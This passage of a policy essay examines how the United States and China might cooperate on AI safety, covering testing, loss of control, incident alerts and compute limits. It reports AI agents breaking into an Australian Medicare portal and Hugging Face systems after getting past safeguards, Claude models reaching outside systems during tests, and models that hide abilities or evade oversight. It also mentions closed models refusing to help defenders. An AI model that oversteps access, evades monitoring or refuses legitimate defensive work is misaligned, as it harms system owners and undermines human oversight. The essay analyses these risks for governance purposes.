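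| Agreement | Risks | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; simulated attacks |
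| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

"Controls on inputs" means limits on data and computing power, so the chip dispute falls in the bottom row. Agreement is strongest on matters that few people would dispute.

Much of the American evidence is out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the topics two countries agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

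Similar wording can also hide a disagreement. Experts from both countries, meeting in Beijing in October 2025, noted that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), they therefore thought compatible testing methods were a more realistic early goal than identical standards.

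Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four kinds of joint work by the risks each poses to a country that cooperates with a rival. The work might make AI in general more powerful, help the rival more than the country itself, expose secrets, or let the rival plant a hidden weakness. Relying on argument and examples rather than experiments, they judged verification research and writing shared protocols easier to cooperate on than building shared infrastructure or developing evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do.

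Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, and verification confirms a claim already made. Evaluation methods are riskier to share because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival can use the same methods to improve its own. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" is useful in testing, and some developers now build the instruction into their systems.

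The two studies therefore give different advice about testing. Siddiqui and colleagues want the governments to discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security, which Bucknall and colleagues consider the riskiest area for cooperation. Officials could reconcile the two by agreeing on which dangers to test for and which results would be alarming, without sharing the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues mention an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the bomb.

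### Weapons and the people who might use them

An epidemic that a terrorist starts in one country can reach the other, so both governments gain if AI models refuse to help start one. Officials could exchange lists of the stages of weapon-making to test, and compare how they judge whether a model gives a beginner more help than a web search would. This would disclose little about any model. The test questions are riskier to share, because a good list of the points where beginners go wrong also teaches beginners what to avoid. Sharing test scores would reveal how capable each country's models are in biology.

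Chinese and American documents differ in how they treat the risk of AI helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. A Chinese standards body mentioned these weapons in a 2024 safety standard, then dropped the reference from a later draft. A Chinese state research institute tested models for content about hazardous chemicals, which it classed as forbidden along with gambling and pornography. In the American documents, the question was how much a model adds to what a weapon-maker could already find. A first meeting could usefully discuss that difference.

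The shelved dispute here is over open-weight models. Anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, so many biosecurity controls work only if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Almost all Chinese models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see pressure on them as an attempt to hold back its industry. They would prefer that both countries work on making open models safer, which is an unsolved technical problem.

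Talks about non-state actors would run into the same dispute sooner. After the Beijing summit, Bessent spoke of a protocol to make sure that such actors "don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander). But once a model's weights are published, nobody can keep them from terrorists. The governments would do better to begin with misuse they have already seen and with protecting unpublished weights from theft, which Siddiqui and colleagues found to be a worry in both countries. Sharing cases of misuse would reveal something about how companies detect it and what intelligence agencies know. It would also raise the question of who counts as a non-state actor, which caused trouble under the 2015 cyber rule because some hackers worked partly for the state.

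China may be moving closer to the American position on its own. Its government is preparing to require that the most capable Chinese models stay closed and available only to approved users, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*. Chinese leaders fear that the United States could use those models against Chinese networks, much as American officials fear the reverse.

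### Flaws in software that both countries use

American and Chinese companies run much of the same open-source software, so a fix published by its maintainers protects both. In the simplest exchange, companies in either country could use their AI models to find flaws and report them directly to the maintainers, without going through their governments. The two governments could issue a joint statement encouraging this. Kimmel thinks that such a statement might help but that the work itself would require close cooperation.

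Until someone repairs a flaw, though, spies can also use it to break in. A list of the flaws a model has found shows how good that model is at attacking computers, and an intelligence agency may prefer to keep the most useful ones for itself. This subject therefore touches on the dispute over espionage. It also touches on a newer dispute over access to American models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic shared it with a group that grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government applied export controls to the model itself.

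A Chinese official could fairly ask why China should join a campaign to repair shared software when it is not allowed to use the best tool. China's computers benefit from the published repairs whether or not it joins, so Beijing has a reason to welcome the work but little reason to contribute.

### Testing models and keeping them under control

An exchange on pre-release testing would cover how to design tests, how to find out whether a model is hiding an ability, and how to respond to worrying results. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests a rough standard for what to share. If a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Washington should probably want its adversaries to adopt it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but by this standard, some benefit to the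 other side's capabilities is not enough reason to refuse an exchange. Sheehan adds that the United States could also learn from China, which has four years' experience of requiring companies to register and test their models.

Sharing detailed test results would indirectly raise the chip dispute. If Chinese companies showed American officials how their unreleased models performed, the officials could judge how well the export controls were working and adjust them. Sharing test methods but not scores avoids this.

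Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Experts from the two countries could compare how they build sandboxes, which are closed computer environments for testing a model without giving it access to real systems, and how they detect a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Topics for Track IIs* recommends safety methods that add little to what a model can do, such as software that detects when a system starts acting strangely. Companies would have to admit some embarrassing failures to make the exchange useful, but explaining how they confine a model would reveal less about its power than sharing its biology score.

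In the 2024 documents, Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China, and much more in the United States, about models that copy themselves or evade oversight. Scientists have gone further than their governments on these risks. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects joint statements by Chinese and Western researchers, including a 2023 call for leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The scientists could agree on this partly because they didn't have to carry it out. Officials can discuss confining a model without discussing chips, until someone proposes not training the model at all.

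### One alert, step by step

Incident alerts look like the easiest topic, since each government only has to tell the other that something has gone wrong. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public. Two events in 2026 show what governments would likely share and what they would likely withhold.

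In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Suppose instead that the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry and that the AI incident channel was working.

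1. OpenAI notices what its agent has done. The best evidence is the agent's log, which is also something the company would hate to hand over, because it shows the agent's instructions, its tools and how it got past the safeguards.

2. The company tells the US government, but first has to work out whom to call. The Commerce Department has people who test models, Homeland Security deals with break-ins, the State Department has the diplomats, and the Treasury has led the AI talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has an institution that brings such skills and powers together. The company's lawyers will also want to know whether a report could lead to a prosecution.

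3. Washington decides whether to warn Beijing. Officials must make sure that no American agency was behind the break-in, because a false report of an accident would ruin the channel. They also have to consider that a warned ministry will search its whole network, and may find American spies who really are there. That alone could be a reason to say nothing.

4. The first message goes out within a day or two. It gives the address of the portal, the time of entry, whether the agent is still active, what it is known to have copied or changed, and a person to contact. It need not name the model or explain the cause.

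5. Beijing acknowledges the message, closes the hole and checks its own records. It does not have to accept that the break-in was an accident.

6. Weeks later, Washington explains the cause. This is the hardest message, because "it was an accident" is a statement about intent, and the log is the best proof. The Americans might offer a summary, or show the relevant part to a few Chinese experts.

Delay makes the last step much harder. If the ministry has a 1 percent chance of discovering the intruder on any given day, there is a 3 percent chance after three days that it has already done so and drawn its own conclusions. After 90 days, about as long as Australia waited, the chance is 60 percent, and an explanation would look like an excuse.

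If someone in a third country had been running a downloaded Chinese model, there might have been no company log and no government with a clear duty to report. But open weights helped the victim in another case. OpenAI's models also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that closed American models had refused to help his staff fight the attack, so they used an open Chinese one (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

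In the second event, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Nothing had been broken into, and the companies had told the US government before the announcement. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said that the public faced no immediate threat. The US government also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

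Chinese banks and companies rely on much of the same cryptography, so Beijing would want to know about the weakness. But a detailed alert would give Chinese intelligence a method of attack, and American agencies may hope to use the weakness themselves. Chinese mathematicians would learn from even a bare warning that there is something to find. Washington can avoid most of these problems by publicly urging everyone to move to newer standards, which the companies say are unaffected, instead of sending Beijing a special message.

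Governments will therefore be most willing to report accidents that the victim would probably discover anyway, and least willing to report discoveries that give them an advantage. If they define an "incident" as an AI system's unauthorised entry into the other country's computers, they will leave out the December case and much else, but they will have a rule they might keep.

### Amodei's stages at the Security Council

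On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi's talks with Trump at the White House, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei proposed by video that governments begin with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), they would then build ways to assess advanced models and verify commitments. Roytburg describes the last stage as a global alert system. Borenstein and Peltz's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026) mentions common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control.

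The first stage would require little of governments. The United States and China have both joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which already forbids them to make such weapons by any method. The convention has no inspection system, so repeating the ban for AI would add emphasis but no way to detect violations. The second stage is far harder. Washington and Beijing skipped it two days later, when they agreed to set up alerts before they had any way to verify anything. That order makes sense for two rivals, because an alert can be useful even when the sender withholds most of the facts.

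Amodei's company, Anthropic, had disclosed four cases that summer in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during tests, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted fast reporting and secure channels for sharing new threats.

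Kratsios, speaking for the White House, rejected any "new global governance structure". Pakistan's foreign minister warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg also points out that large, well-funded companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could meet heavy testing requirements most easily. The tests are still necessary, but this advantage is a good reason to let others help write them.

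### Safety in parallel

Sheehan would avoid the chip dispute by leaving bargaining out of the talks. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", the United States and China would each make their own models safer for the sake of their own security, whatever the other did. Officials and experts would meet to share testing methods and explain what they are doing. He thinks this would make both sides' models safer and also calm the race between them, because leaders who know nothing of a rival's precautions will assume there are none. The meetings would not depend on trust, because even though American officials cannot take a Chinese promise at face value, they can usually tell after a long technical discussion whether the other side has thought seriously about a problem.

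He would walk away if China offered more safety work in return for looser chip controls, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly. This argument is persuasive for testing, where outsiders can't easily tell careful work from a show of it, but weaker for actions they can check. Gorbachev had mixed reasons for agreeing to destroy his medium-range missiles, but they were still destroyed.

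Parallel action also cannot restrain a government that wants to go faster than is safe. Sheehan concedes that it "might well prove insufficient" and treats binding agreements as a bonus. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, is also wary of anything more ambitious for now. At a Brookings event in October, he said arms control was not the right model for AI, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He suggested standards, principles and guidelines instead.

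### Plan A, and why it would need a count of chips

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, thinks the main danger is building systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which is also a recommendation called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments together delay such systems from 2030 to 2040 while safety research continues. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan essentially an arms control deal, since each country could take its time without fearing that the other was racing ahead. On this view, the narrow tracks miss the main problem, because an alert about an escaped system is of little use if the system is much more capable than the people trying to stop it.

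A related proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. That number is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform in a second, times the share of that capacity put to use, times the seconds of training. Take 25,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assume 40 percent of that is useful. In 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, they perform

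25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10⁷ = 10²⁶ operations,

the level above which Biden's executive order required companies to report a model. With 100,000 chips the same run takes 29 days. An inspector who doesn't know how many chips a country has, or where they are, cannot rule out a second run in another building.

Verification would therefore begin with a declaration of chips. China would have to list the chips it had made and those its companies had obtained despite American controls, which would show Washington where its controls had failed. The negotiators would then have to set a limit. If they froze both countries at their existing levels, China would be agreeing by treaty to stay behind the United States. If they set an equal ceiling, Beijing would ask why it should not be free to buy enough chips to reach it. Either way, they would be bargaining over how much computing power each country may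 have, which is the dispute the present talks leave out.

The equipment for verifying an agreement would cause problems too. The proposed agreement relies on tracking chips and verifying their use. Fudan University describes bills that members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to require location checks in controlled chips, to stop buyers diverting them. A device that helps verify a treaty could therefore also enforce an export ban, and a Chinese official could not know which purpose would come first. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors inside a data centre could also learn about its hardware and security. The two countries could still research verification together without agreeing to use it. If they published the designs and paid outsiders to find faults, neither could easily hide a weakness in them.

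A limit on operations would also weaken with time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given result every year, then after three years a fixed limit would allow models that would once have needed eight times as many operations. Partly for this reason, the proposed agreement would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs, though research is harder to detect than a data centre.

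Kimmel doubts that Beijing would accept anything like Plan A. He thinks Beijing might see it as a covert way to contain China, and notes that China is building up its nuclear forces rather than negotiating limits while it is behind. Some supporters of Plan A also worry about doing it badly. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause could use up political support and the leader's advantage while chips accumulated, making the race faster afterwards.

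One version avoids some of these difficulties. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox. He reasons that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. The first step would not require China to declare its chips. It would be risky, though, because China could soon be able to advance without American progress. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. That estimate is consistent with both this possibility and Kokotajlo's view that China is following closely. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing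 the Frontier* (2026) makes a smaller request, that the two governments at least start discussing the pace of development.

### Stalling, spying and a blockade by another name

American hawks suspect that China would use the talks to delay decisions it dislikes while giving up very little. They also point to poor enforcement of China's earlier promises on cyber-espionage and trade. Kimmel takes this suspicion seriously, noting that either government might want a dialogue merely to add a line to a summit document or to look responsible, and that words such as "secure" and "controllable" can refer to protecting a country's industry as well as its users.

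So far the talks do not seem to have delayed much, since Washington kept tightening its chip controls. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants even stricter controls, said in an interview quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander that escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". The worry about giving away knowledge is better founded, but it applies to some topics much more than others. The recipient of an alert that contains an address and a time learns nothing about how to build a model, but might learn a lot from a joint exercise in drawing out a model's best performance.

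Chinese suspicion is almost the reverse. Kimmel cites a commentary in Chinese state media accusing the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. According to Fudan University, Anthropic published a report on 14 May, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing, arguing that advanced chips remain essential for training the best models and warning that Chinese companies could exploit gaps in the controls. Four months later Amodei, the company's head, asked the Security Council for cooperation on safety. He can consistently believe that China should have fewer chips and that both countries should avoid a disaster, but a Chinese official who hears both arguments from the same company has some reason to wonder whether the second serves the first.

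Beijing would more readily trust an American safety proposal that also burdened American companies, or that would still make sense without the chip controls. A requirement to report within two days when an AI agent breaks into a computer system meets both conditions. It would burden OpenAI as much as any Chinese company, and in 2026 OpenAI would have been among the first companies required to file a report.
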